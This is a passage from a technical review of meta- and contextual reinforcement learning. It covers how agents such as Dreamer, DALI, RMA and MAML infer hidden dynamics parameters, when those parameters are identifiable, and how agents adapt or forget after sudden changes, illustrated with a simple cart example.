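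In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to Dreamer. Dreamer's fixed-size memory has to hold both the robot's motion and clues about the physics, and noise takes up some of the space. Their method, DALI, adds an encoder that reads only the last K observations and actions. They prove that a short window can contain nearly all the information needed to identify the parameter. In their example, 64 steps of a 1,000-step episode are enough. The proof assumes that the parameter stays fixed within an episode, that the agent explores, and that observations far apart in time are nearly independent.

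Röder and colleagues also show that DALI's memory retains at least as much information about the parameter as Dreamer's, minus a small error. This is weaker than their claim that it retains more, because the inequality would still hold if the two were equal. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how well the resulting policy performs, which has to be tested by experiment.

### A task variable inside Dreamer

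Gospodinov and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, between Dreamer and a copy of it with an explicit task variable. Their formal model, the HiP-POMDP, hides both the state and the parameter. It is a tuple

(S, A, O, C, L, p_s, p_o, r, p_c)

where S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations, and L is the set of possible values of the task variable l. This variable affects the dynamics p_s(s'|s,a,l), the observations p_o(o|s,l) and the reward r(s,a,l). The agent infers l from a context in C, which p_c(C_l|l) generates. In the experiments, the context is the last 20 transitions, each with its reward.

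A network called a set encoder reads each transition separately and outputs an estimate x_n of the task variable with a variance σ_n². The agent then combines the estimates with a prior of mean μ₀ and variance σ₀²:

1/σ_l² = 1/σ₀² + Σ_n 1/σ_n²

μ_l = μ₀ + σ_l² · Σ_n (x_n − μ₀)/σ_n²

Informative transitions count for more because they have low variances. For the cart, x_n would be the distance moved in the direction of the push and σ_n² would be 0.25. This gives the same update as the filter for a fixed gain, but with only the last 20 pushes in memory. With the earlier prior (mean 0.75, variance 0.0625), the estimate for a healthy motor averages 0.96. After 20 pushes with the worn motor, no earlier pushes remain in memory and the estimate averages 0.54.

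Every part of the world model and the policy receives l. While the agent acts, it infers l again at every step, but during imagination it holds l fixed for all 15 steps. This is reasonable if the dynamics rarely change within 15 steps. However, because l is fixed, the agent never imagines learning something new about its task, so training in imagination gives it no reason to try an action just to find out the motor's condition.

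Gospodinov and colleagues compared this agent with plain Dreamer and with an "oracle" that received the true change as an input, using ten random seeds for each. They disturbed a running robot's joints in one test and altered a hopping robot's mass and inertia in another. The task variable improved performance, most of all when the change came within an episode, and the agent sometimes performed about as well as the oracle.

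The task variable helped much less in further tests. Under other changes to the physics of a running robot and a walker, plain Dreamer did about as well as the agent with the task variable, even when the physics changed every 200 steps. When several aspects of the physics changed together, the oracle learned more slowly than plain Dreamer. The researchers suggest that plain Dreamer does well because the best behaviour stays in the same region of states and only the way to get there changes.

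When the goal changed instead, plain Dreamer failed and the task variable helped a great deal. A simpler explanation than the need for an explicit estimate is that plain Dreamer lacked information about past rewards. In the algorithm that Gospodinov and colleagues describe, Dreamer's memory receives observations and actions, while rewards are predicted but never used as input. If a robot's target speed appears only in its rewards, plain Dreamer cannot infer the target. The set encoder does receive the rewards. A fair test would give past rewards to both agents, which is easy to do. Ni and colleagues found that adding past rewards to a recurrent agent's inputs raised its return by about a third in one task.

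### Being told the parameter and having to infer it

If an agent that has the hidden parameter does no better than one that doesn't, a context encoder would help little. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) gave DreamerV3 the true parameter in two ways. One version added it to the observation. The other, the contextual recurrent state-space model, fed it to the memory update, the predictors and the policy. They compared both with a Dreamer trained under the same varied conditions but not given the parameter, and with one trained under a single condition.

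The test closest to a worn motor varied the strength of a walker's actuators. A score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an expert trained for that strength or a similar one. These are the scores when the agent received measurements instead of camera images:

| Agent | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one strength | 0.885 | 0.479 |
| Trained on many, strength hidden | 0.959 | 0.571 |
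| True strength added to the observation | 0.926 | 0.597 |
| True strength throughout the model | 0.998 | 0.674 |

Inside the training range, the agent that had to infer the strength scored only 0.04 below the best agent that was given it. Outside the range, the gap was about 0.10. But when gravity and strength both varied, the agent from which they were hidden scored 0.764 outside the range, while the agent given the true values throughout its model scored 0.677. Giving an agent the true value can evidently hurt its performance when its network was never trained on such values.

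DALI has to infer the parameter. Its encoder g reads the last K observations and actions and outputs a vector c_t, which Röder and colleagues train by predicting the next observation:

L = ‖o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t, c_t)‖²

An optional second term makes c_t and Dreamer's latent state predictable from each other. In the version they report, Dreamer then receives c_t alongside the observation. They tested it with ten seeds on the walker and on a task where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup.

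Inside the training range, all the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.97, so there was little to choose between them. Outside it, the scores were:

| Task | Plain Dreamer | DALI | True value with the observation | True value throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, measurements | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Ball in cup, images | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Walker, measurements | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

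DALI nearly doubled plain Dreamer's score on the ball task and beat the agents that were given the true hidden parameter. On the walker task with images, an agent given the true parameter scored slightly higher than DALI, at 0.777 against 0.758. The gains on the ball task are less conclusive than they look, because all the scores are low and the runs varied widely. A randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen Dreamer run only a little more than 60% of the time. The table also uses the better version of DALI for each task, with the second training term for the ball and without it for the walker. DALI's encoder is a transformer that plain Dreamer lacks, so some of the gain may come from the larger network.

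*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) combines the two lines of work. It infers the hidden parameter by predicting the dynamics, as DALI does, and uses a hypernetwork to pass the result to the policy and the value estimate.

### When the state gives the parameter away

*When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, October 2026) gives another possible explanation for the near ties inside the training range. An agent's current state may already reveal the hidden parameter, or the parameter may make little difference in the states the agent visits. In either case, an encoder can add almost nothing, so comparing agents with and without one can't show which design is better.

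The cart shows how a state can reveal a parameter. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be 1.0 (a healthy motor) or 0.5 (a worn one), the cart starts at 0, and the agent always pushes forward. The state includes the number of steps left, so the agent knows how many pushes it has made. After nine pushes, the cart's average position is 9 with a healthy motor and 4.5 with a worn one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both cases. An agent with no memory can identify the motor correctly 93% of the time by checking whether the cart has passed 6.75.

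Smirnov and colleagues measure what is left to learn with a quantity they call predictive headroom. It is the information that the hidden parameter θ adds about the next state once the agent knows the current state and action:

headroom = I(θ; s'|s,a) = E[ KL( p(s'|s,a,θ) ‖ p̄(s'|s,a) ) ]

Here p̄, the best prediction without θ, averages the dynamics over all values of θ, weighting each value by its probability given state s and action a. For the cart, the headroom is about 0.11 nats at the first push, when the position reveals nothing about θ, and about 0.02 nats at the tenth.

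To separate the two causes of low headroom, Smirnov and colleagues calculated three versions. The "fixed" version compares the dynamics across a standard set of states and actions, with every value of θ weighted as in the prior. The "matched" version keeps those weights but uses the states and actions that the agent actually visits. The "visited" version is the headroom itself, which also takes into account what each state reveals about θ. They collected 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three simulated environments:

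| Environment | Hidden parameter | Fixed | Matched | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, in a grid | Direction and strength of drift | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance, in a grid | How often actions fail | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor, in a plane | Which of four corners pulls | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The wind changes the dynamics a great deal, but its effect on prediction falls by over 90% by the last column. Some of this drop occurs because the agent spends time against walls, where the wind can't move it any further. Most of it occurs because the wind blows the agent to one side of the grid, so the agent's position shows which way the wind is blowing. Similarly, the attractor's steady pull shows up in position and velocity.

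Resistance is low in all three columns, so the state does not reveal any hidden information. Four of the seven actions have no effect in an empty grid even when they succeed, so it makes no difference there if they fail.

If evidence builds up in the state, moving the agent to a random state should remove it. Resetting the agent's position and direction every ten steps raised the headroom for wind from 0.078 to 0.411, and resetting them every two steps raised it to 0.723. For the attractor, resetting the position alone every ten steps raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143. Resetting the velocity to zero as well raised it to 0.473, so the velocity held much of the evidence. Resets also change which states the agent visits, and Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the removal of evidence.

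These results make a tie between two agents much harder to interpret. The close scores of Prasanna and colleagues inside the training range, the further tests of Gospodinov and colleagues and the 65-parameter walker could all reflect low headroom. If so, an agent without any memory might have done just as well, and the ties are not evidence that a recurrent memory infers the parameter well. Ni and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both included a memoryless agent, which is an easy way to check. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) checks more directly, by testing a world model on the same questions with different amounts of context. The model's accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of rules rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with the most, so in that environment the history contains information that the current state does not.

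Low headroom is only a possible explanation for the ties, because Smirnov and colleagues did not measure headroom in any of the earlier robot experiments. Their data also came from random actions, and headroom could be higher or lower in the states a trained policy visits. They trained no policies, and accurate one-step prediction does not guarantee good actions. The cart's headroom never exceeds about 0.11 nats, yet an agent that mistakes a worn motor for a healthy one can stop at 2 instead of 4.

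Their hidden parameter also stays fixed throughout each episode. If the motor fails partway through a trip, the position can mislead the agent. After five pushes with a healthy motor and four with a worn one, the cart is at 7 on average, which is above 6.75 and so still suggests a healthy motor. An agent would then need information about the cart's recent movements, which the current position doesn't provide. This may be why Gospodinov and colleagues saw the largest gains from their task variable when the physics changed within an episode, although their further tests with such changes showed little difference.

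### Parameters that no agent can recover

Sometimes neither the state nor the history contains the answer. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it give different probabilities to the data. Suppose the cart's gain is the battery level multiplied by the motor's efficiency. A half-empty battery with a perfect motor and a full battery with a motor at half efficiency both give a gain of 0.5. For two such explanations, θ and θ', Bayes' rule gives

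b(θ)/b(θ') = P_Θ(θ)/P_Θ(θ') · Π_t [ p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,θ) / p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,θ') ]

Every factor in the product is 1, so the odds stay at their prior value however many pushes the agent makes. Neither a context encoder nor a recurrent memory can separate the two explanations.

This is harmless for the current trip, but it matters the next morning, when the battery has recharged and a worn motor would still be worn. An encoder that outputs a single best guess can also introduce a further error. If the two explanations are equally likely, the guess with the smallest squared error is a level of 0.75 and an efficiency of 0.75. That implies a gain of 0.5625, which is inconsistent with both explanations. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) translates a robot controller's internal estimate into a distribution over physical parameters rather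 than a single value.

An encoder may also fail to separate parameters even when the data would allow it. When Röder and colleagues changed the most influential of the eight numbers in DALI's estimate, the imagined ball swung as if the string had become shorter and gravity stronger, both of which make a ball swing faster. DALI trains its encoder to predict the next observation, and a single number covering both effects can be enough for that.

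In other cases, the agent hasn't tried the action that would reveal the parameter. The cart, for example, needs pushes in both directions to tell wind from wear. Forward pushes alone can't distinguish a gain of 1.0 with no wind from a gain of 0.5 with a wind of 0.5. A policy that chooses actions partly for the information they provide can collect the missing evidence, which an encoder can't do.

*Ada-Diffuser* gives conditions under which an agent can recover a hidden variable that changes over time. What happens next must depend only on the present observation, action and hidden value. The observations must also vary enough that different beliefs about the hidden value lead to different predictions. And each hidden value must leave its own mark on the way one observation leads to the next. To express this last condition, take two possible earlier observations, y and ȳ, and two possible later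 ones, x and x̄. The following ratio must differ between any two hidden values c:

k = p(x|y,c) · p(x̄|ȳ,c) / [ p(x̄|y,c) · p(x|ȳ,c) ]

For the cart with wind, if y and ȳ are positions at which the agent made pushes a and ā, and σ² is the noise variance, this works out as

ln k = (x − x̄) · [ (y − ȳ) + g·(a − ā) ] / σ²

The gain appears in the result as long as the two pushes differ, but the wind cancels out because it adds the same amount to every movement. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a steady wind, even though an agent that knew the gain could easily estimate the wind. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Ada-Diffuser* reports that they held for simulated robots in changing wind, where the effect need not be a constant shift.

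When the conditions hold, four consecutive observations are enough to recover the correct belief about the hidden value, up to an invertible transformation. The network might represent the gain as 2g or −g, but the policy can learn to use either. One of the four observations comes after the moment being estimated, so a robot in operation gets its best estimate one step late. The correct belief can still be imprecise. Four positions of the cart give three movements, and the average of three movements has a standard error of 0.29, more than half the difference between a healthy motor and a worn one.

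## Changes that lie outside the training range

Even when the data are sufficient to identify a hidden parameter, the agent may never have trained on anything like its value. If the gain in the earlier example of the cart with crossed motor wires instead goes from 1 to −1, every push moves the cart a full step the wrong way. A person watching would see the problem within two or three pushes, but an agent that trained only on gains between 0.5 and 1 may never work it out.

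An agent that meets dynamics outside its training range can adapt in two ways. It can keep its weights fixed and infer the change from recent experience, which is fast and, as Run and Ding point out, doesn't require running an optimiser after deployment. Or it can change its weights, which usually takes longer but can in principle let it fit dynamics it wasn't trained on.

### The nearest familiar value

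Suppose the agent's prior spreads evenly over gains from 0.5 to 1. With crossed wires, a forward push moves the cart by −1 on average. After n typical pushes, Bayes' rule gives the belief

b(g) ∝ exp(−2n(g + 1)²) for 0.5 ≤ g ≤ 1, and 0 elsewhere

Every gain in the range fits the data badly, but 0.5 fits best. One typical push is about 33 times as likely under a gain of 0.5 as under a gain of 1. After ten pushes the estimate is 0.52, with a standard deviation of less than 0.02, so the agent is nearly certain that its motor is badly worn. With a worn motor, it would need to push forward more, so it pushes forward ten times and ends the trip at −10. Seven pushes back and three forward would have taken it to 4.

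A neural context encoder tends to make the same mistake, because training rewarded it only for outputs that represent familiar gains. It may also behave less predictably, since training never determined its output for a cart that moves backwards. Even if the encoder produced the equivalent of −1, the policy would not have been trained on that input. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) describes both problems for RL². Its memory may fail to represent an unfamiliar task, and its fixed weights may process the memory incorrectly, even with unlimited data.

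The nearest value seen in training is often good enough, though. If the true gain were 0.4 and the agent estimated it as 0.5, it would plan eight pushes and stop at 3.2 instead of 4.

### Half a second of walking

The strongest case for inference with fixed weights comes from a four-legged robot. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, a method whose full name is Rapid Motor Adaptation, first trained a walking policy in simulation with access to 17 facts about its situation. These included friction, the load on its back and the strength of each of its 12 motors. One network, μ, compressed the 17 numbers, e, into eight. A second network, φ, then learned to estimate the eight from the robot's last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

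z = μ(e)

ẑ = φ(last 50 states and actions), trained to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖²

The real robot cannot measure e, so its policy uses the estimate ẑ instead. The robot updates ẑ ten times a second and chooses an action 100 times a second. During φ's training, the simulated robot walked using φ's own estimates, which were very poor at first, so φ also learned from stumbles. The simulator changed the robot's conditions at random, every 250 steps on average, so φ also practiced on sudden changes that most meta-training leaves out.

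The policy was trained for 1.2 billion time steps, equivalent to about 139 days of walking, which took a day to simulate on a desktop computer.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes using its estimate of the eight numbers, and in 76.2% when given the true values. A single policy trained to cope with all conditions without an estimate succeeded in 62.4%. A method that searched for the best eight numbers by trial and error succeeded in only 41.7%, even with 40,000 steps of extra experience. The test put this slow method at a large disadvantage, because 40,000 steps take 400 seconds and the conditions changed about once a second.

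These tests went only slightly beyond the training range. The maximum load rose from 6 to 7 kg, and motor strength varied from 0.88 to 1.22 times normal instead of from 0.90 to 1.10. A motor at half strength is far outside both strength ranges, and a reversed motor is even further outside them.

The real robot went further. It carried up to 12 kg, its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. It walked across a foam mattress and through tall vegetation, neither of which the simulation contained, and crossed an oily sheet with plastic wrapped round its feet in 90% of runs. It got down the steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials. (The indoor tests had only five trials each, so their success rates are rough.)

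Kumar and colleagues explain that the estimate doesn't have to be correct as long as it leads to the right action. If a mattress affects the legs much as some mixture of friction, load and rough ground did in simulation, estimating that mixture produces a suitable gait. This doesn't work for crossed wires, because no condition in the training range has a similar effect.

### Would the agent ever learn the task?

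Researchers call a learning algorithm consistent if, given unlimited data, it would find the right solution to any task. By convention, MAML counts as consistent because it adapts by gradient descent, which can keep improving a network on whatever data it receives. RL² and VariBAD count as inconsistent because their weights stay fixed. Xiong and colleagues concede that deep reinforcement learning rarely has this property in the strict sense, so they measured what happens with a large but limited amount of data. Their score is

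C = (R_meta − R_0) / (R_scratch − R_0)

where R_0 is the return of an untrained network, R_meta is the return of the meta-trained agent after it has adapted to the new task, and R_scratch is the return of an agent that learned the new task from scratch with the same amount of data. A score of 1 means that the meta-trained agent did as well as the new one, and 0 means that it did no better than an untrained network.

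They tested RL² and VariBAD both in the usual way and with gradient updates to all their weights during the new task. The average scores on tasks outside the training range were:

| New task | MAML | RL², fixed | RL², updated | VariBAD, fixed | VariBAD, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal on another side of a circle | 0.80 | −0.49 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.91 |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
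| New target speed for a running robot | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.99 |
| Running in a direction instead of at a speed | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| A different robot body | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD almost completely failed. The negative scores probably come from agents that walked straight to the wrong side of the circle, which scores lower than wandering near the middle. Once their weights could change, both methods improved on every task, and VariBAD roughly matched MAML on three of the five. The limit therefore comes from freezing the weights, and a designer can remove it while keeping a context encoder.

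Only the change of body altered the dynamics, and it altered much else too, so the table is weaker evidence about worn or reversed motors. The adaptation was also slow. The agents had between 2 and 10 million steps for each new task, and 2 million steps take 28 hours at 20 steps a second. After training on the wrong range, the updated versions of RL² and VariBAD usually learned the circle task with frequent rewards more slowly than an agent that started from scratch.

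MAML's score of 0.00 shows that a method can be consistent in theory and still fail to adapt in practice. After training on goals to the left, it explored only the left side, so a goal on the right gave it no reward. Every gradient was therefore zero, and its weights did not change. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, likewise report that the choice of training tasks strongly affects MAML, and that a poor choice can make its adaptation shallow or unstable.

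### Updating a model at every step

An agent that learns from prediction errors doesn't have to wait for a reward. With crossed wires, every push contradicts its model of the dynamics. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used this signal to adapt a model at every step, in two versions. The gradient version applies MAML's update to L, the model's prediction loss. Meta-training chooses starting weights θ from which an update on the last M steps makes the model predict the next K steps well:

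min_θ E[ L(next K steps; θ') ], with θ' = θ − α ∇_θ L(last M steps; θ)

For a simulated running robot, M and K were both 32. The recurrent version replaces the gradient step with a network that updates its memory. Both versions treat each short stretch of experience as a separate task, so nobody has to define the tasks or announce a change. However, they assume the dynamics stay the same within each stretch.

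In use, the agent repeats four steps:

1. Update the model on the last M steps.
2. Simulate many possible action sequences with the updated model (2,500 for the running robot, each 15 steps long) and use the results to choose an action.
3. Carry out that action and record the result.
4. Return the weights to θ and start again.

The cart shows how this procedure helps and where it falls short. Suppose the model is x' = x + θa, with θ starting at 0.75, squared error loss and α = 0.25. One gradient step covers half the distance to the observed average of −1, giving θ' = −0.125. Unlike the belief confined to 0.5–1, the updated model has the right sign, which is enough for a cart that replans after every push. But because the weights reset to 0.75 each time, the estimate stays near −0.125 however long the wires remain crossed. Six consecutive steps without resetting would bring it to −0.97. An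 agent that updates its weights is still limited by its training if it only ever takes one step from the same starting point.

Nagabandi and colleagues tested the method on simulated failures. They disabled a different joint of the running robot in each training run, then tested it with a disabled joint that had always worked in training. They did the same with the legs of a four-legged robot. In other tests, a joint or leg failed partway through a run, or the robot met a hill much steeper than any in training. Each agent trained on the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience.

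With this little data, the new method beat the alternatives in every test, and the gradient version generally did better than the recurrent one. An ordinary model that took gradient steps without meta-training adapted too slowly, and when the change was fast, it did worse than a model that never adapted. The result therefore depended on starting weights from which a single gradient step helps, not on gradient descent alone.

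The researchers also ran the gradient version on a small, real six-legged robot. They collected about 30 minutes of random movement each on carpet, styrofoam and turf. On those surfaces, the robot followed paths about as well with the adaptive model as with an ordinary one. When it lost a leg, climbed a slope or pulled a load, none of which had occurred in training, the adaptive model kept it much closer to the intended path than the ordinary model did. The adaptive model adjusted in less than a second.

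A further experiment trained five models of a simulated arm on equal amounts of data, but with different ranges of outside forces pushing on the arm. The model trained on the widest range did best, and the one trained with no outside force did worst. The other three did about equally well against a constant force outside all their ranges. Performance did not drop sharply at the edge of the training range.

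### Reversed joints

The missing leg was new, but it resembled the failures that an agent might cover in training. The closest experiment to crossed wires is by Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*. They reversed the controls of three of a running robot's six joints at a time. The sixth joint always worked normally in training and was always reversed in the tests. They did the same to a four-legged robot, reversing four of its eight joints at a time.

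Their agent describes each task with a context of five numbers, which both its dynamics model and its policy take as input. On a new task, it collects 400 steps of experience and adjusts the context by gradient descent until the model predicts well. As described earlier, the new context may still be unfamiliar to the policy. The agent therefore takes states stored from its training tasks, chooses an action in each, and uses the adapted model to predict the outcome under the new dynamics. It trains its policy on these relabelled transitions. Since the model predicts only one step from each real state, its errors don't build up over a long simulation.

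On the running robot, adjusting the context alone worked much better than PEARL, MAML or the gradient method of Nagabandi and colleagues, and retraining the policy improved the result further. On the four-legged robot, adjusting the context alone only matched PEARL, but retraining the policy as well beat it. The dynamics model's weights stayed fixed in these tests. Changing five context inputs was enough for the model to represent the new reversal, but the policy had to be retrained to respond well.

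Every training task included some reversed joints, so the agent had learned what a reversal does and only had to apply it to another joint. An agent trained only on a cart whose motor pushed forwards would not have learned this. In tests with new goals, Mendonca and colleagues also found that every method did worse the further a task lay from the training range.

### Relearning after a sudden change

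Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), distinguishes robustness, which comes from training on many variations in advance, from adaptation after the change. Balloch argues that covering enough variations can require an impossible amount of data in a complex environment, while adaptation doesn't depend on what kind of change occurs. However, an agent that adapts needs further experience after the change.

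One study doubled the length of a simulated walker's thighs after the agent had learned to walk. PPO, a standard algorithm, needed 3.4 million further steps on average to recover. Adding a method that encourages exploration could shorten or lengthen the recovery. The two best methods, one that puts random noise into the network and one that trains a variety of behaviours, needed about 1.7 million steps, and the worst needed 5.2 million. These averages leave out runs that never recovered. Balloch also found that a Dreamer agent could recover faster if its world model and its policy learned from different selections of past experience. After the walker's thighs were shortened, the agent recovered about 1.5 times as fast this way as it did when the experience was chosen at random.

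Another study used small grid worlds and compared PPO, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner, Balloch's own agent. WorldCloner's world model is a list of explicit rules, such as which key opens a door, and it can revise a rule after a single contradiction. It then trains its policy on a mixture of real and imagined experience. The numbers of real steps each agent needed to recover, averaged over three runs, were:

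| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | never | 83,000 |

DreamerV2 did well when the change made its old route unusable, though with the new key it made 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million. It never found the shortcut through the now-safe lava, even after 2.5 million more steps. Because its old route still worked, it avoided the lava and its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly, so training in imagination reinforced the old policy. Its weights could still change, but it never collected the data that would have changed them. MAML failed in a similar way when the goal was on the wrong side of the circle.

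WorldCloner's quick revisions also depend on an environment without noise. In a noisy one, a single weak push of the cart would not be enough reason to rewrite a rule about its motor.

### Seconds against hours

The experiments used different robots and changes of very different difficulty, so their costs are comparable only in order of magnitude:

| Source | What the agent adjusts | Change | Experience needed |
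|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | An estimate of eight numbers | Slippery or soft ground, heavy loads | Less than 1 second |
| Nagabandi and colleagues | A dynamics model, by one gradient step | Missing leg, slopes, loads | Less than 1 second |
| Mendonca and colleagues | A context, then the policy | A newly reversed joint | 400 steps, plus computation |
| Balloch | The whole policy | Thighs twice as long | 1.7 to 5.2 million steps |
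| Xiong and colleagues | The whole agent | New goals or a new body | Up to 2 to 10 million steps |

The model car that relearned to drive with socks on its wheels falls in between, at about 10,000 steps. Changing weights can therefore be as fast as inference if meta-training has prepared them for it, or if the agent changes only a small part of itself. Relearning a whole policy from reward takes hours.

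Kumar and colleagues object to relearning on a robot mainly because the robot could be damaged before it adapts. An earlier method for legged robots needed four to eight minutes of walking to adapt, and they argue that even three to five minutes may be impractical on rocky ground, where a robot with the wrong gait would keep falling. In their own experiments, they stopped after two trials whenever a method failed badly, to protect the hardware, which is not a concern in simulation.

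A policy trained on a wide range of conditions becomes overcautious if it must suit all of them without knowing which one holds, as Kumar and colleagues also point out. Inferring the current condition reduces this overcaution. If the cart had trained on gains from −1 to 1, it would distinguish a healthy motor from a reversed one after one push 98% of the time. Designers can easily train for crossed wires once they have thought of that fault, so the dispute is about how many faults they will fail to anticipate.

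Designers can also choose training tasks more carefully instead of just adding more. The agent in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains on the tasks it handles worst. In one experiment, each training task was defined by two numbers between −3 and 3. On tasks with values out to ±5, the agent came closer to the best possible performance than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks.

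Better memory may extend the range too. In October 2026, *METTA* reported success rates up to about 40 percentage points above those of competing methods on families of robot-arm tasks that were absent from training. This is a large gain, but the arm was undamaged in the new tasks, so the result doesn't show that wider training protects a robot against unfamiliar kinds of damage. Results have been less reassuring when the physics itself left the training range. Even DALI, which did best on the ball-in-cup task outside the range, scored less than half of what it had scored inside.

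An agent could use inference first and change its weights only when inference fails. Xiong and colleagues note that it would need to recognise when a task is outside its training range, because constantly updating the weights slightly reduced performance on some familiar tasks. In the cart example, the agent can recognise this from its prediction errors. Even after it has settled on a gain of 0.5, each forward push leaves the cart 1.5 behind the prediction, or three standard deviations of the noise. The cumulative-sum test described earlier would raise an alarm after about four such pushes. If the true gain were 0.4 and the agent estimated 0.5, the error would be only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the test would almost never raise an alarm. No test of this kind would have helped DreamerV2 find its shortcut, because an agent that stays off the lava makes no prediction errors about it.

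## What to keep and what to discard after a change

After an agent detects a change, it still has a buffer of old transitions, a model trained on them and a policy trained inside that model. It can discard the data, discard the model, store both in case the old dynamics return, or keep everything and continue training.

### Discarding the data

Yang compared three of these options on walker_walk, a simulated task in which a two-legged robot earns reward for walking. A DreamerV3 agent trained for 150,000 frames, and Yang saved it together with its replay buffer. Three copies then continued from this checkpoint for another 130,000 frames. After the first 40,000, either gravity doubled or the gain of the motors halved. The copies responded differently:

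- The passive copy went on training with its full buffer.
- The forgetting copy cut its buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000 and kept all its networks. New experience pushed out the last of the old data within about 10,000 frames.
- The restarted copy reset the parts of its world model that predict latent states, rewards and observations. It kept its encoder and its policy.

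The average returns over three runs were:

| Change | Frames since the change | Passive | Restarted model | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor gain halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor gain halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The passive agent never recovered. The restarted agent's return collapsed a second time while its new model learned from scratch, then caught up. Forgetting beat restarting in the first 30,000 frames of every run, but its later lead was within the variation between runs (56, 23 and 2 points for the weakened motors). Forgetting therefore sped up recovery without clearly making it more complete. The return was around 900 before the change, and even the best agents regained only about half of that. Walking may be harder with weak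 motors or under double gravity, or the agents may have needed more time.

Old data could hold the passive agent back because, if the buffer deletes nothing, old transitions still outnumber new ones by five to three after 90,000 new transitions. Trained on 150,000 healthy pushes and 90,000 weak ones, a model of the cart that predicts a single average movement for every forward push would predict 0.81 when the true figure is 0.5.

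In these comparisons, the experimenters triggered the response at the exact frame of the change. Yang also let the agent's own cumulative-sum test trigger the response after gravity doubled, which delayed it by 200 to 1,000 frames. The agent still beat the passive one by 203 points in the later window, the same margin as with perfect timing. A delay of that size makes little difference when the passive agent is still performing poorly 90,000 frames later.

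The result reversed when gravity rose by half instead of doubling. The passive agent returned to about 900, while the forgetting agent levelled off near 716. Much of the old data was still roughly right, so discarding it did more harm than good.

For the cart, too, discarding the old data helps only after enough new pushes. If the gain falls from 1.0 to 0.9, an estimate from the old data is off by 0.1, and it takes 25 new pushes to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.1. If the gain falls to 0.5, a single new push is as good as all the old data. This is the same window trade-off, with one jump instead of steady change. A neural network has far more to learn than one average, so it needs far more new data before discarding the old data helps.

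The buffer's size may be another reason for the 716. Yang does not describe raising the buffer's limit again after the old data was discarded. If the limit stayed at 10,000, the agent learned from a very small buffer for the rest of the run, which can hurt performance even when all the data in it is correct. An agent that flushed its buffer and then let it grow again might have done better. Yang suggests making the amount of forgetting depend on the size of the alarm, which would also help with mild changes.

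The evidence covers one robot and one task. All the runs started from the same checkpoint, so they differ only in what happened afterwards. Each run included a single sudden, permanent change, after which an agent has no reason to keep a record of the old dynamics. A record would be useful to a robot that puts down its load every evening, because its old dynamics return.

### A library of models

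*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents model-based context detection (MBCD), in which an agent keeps a separate model for every regime it meets. The idea goes back to a 2006 paper by da Silva and other colleagues, whose agent scored several models by how well they predicted and created a new one when none did well. That agent could handle only finite sets of states and actions. Hadoux and colleagues added a cumulative-sum test in 2014, and MBCD extended the approach to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and torques.

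For each regime, MBCD stores a dataset, a policy and an ensemble of five neural networks. The ensemble predicts the next state and reward as a normal distribution. The agent keeps a running sum for every stored model k:

W_k ← max(0, W_k + ln[ p_k(s',r|s,a) / p_now(s',r|s,a) ])

Here p_now is the model in use. The sum grows when model k fits recent transitions better than p_now does, and the agent switches to model k when W_k passes a threshold h.

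The agent has no model of a regime it has never encountered, so it uses another sum, W_new, to detect one. For a single measured quantity, each step adds (e² − δ²)/2 to W_new, where e is the current model's error in standard deviations and δ is the smallest change the designer cares about. If W_new passes the threshold before the other sums, the agent creates a new model with an empty dataset and starts the new policy as a copy of the previous one.

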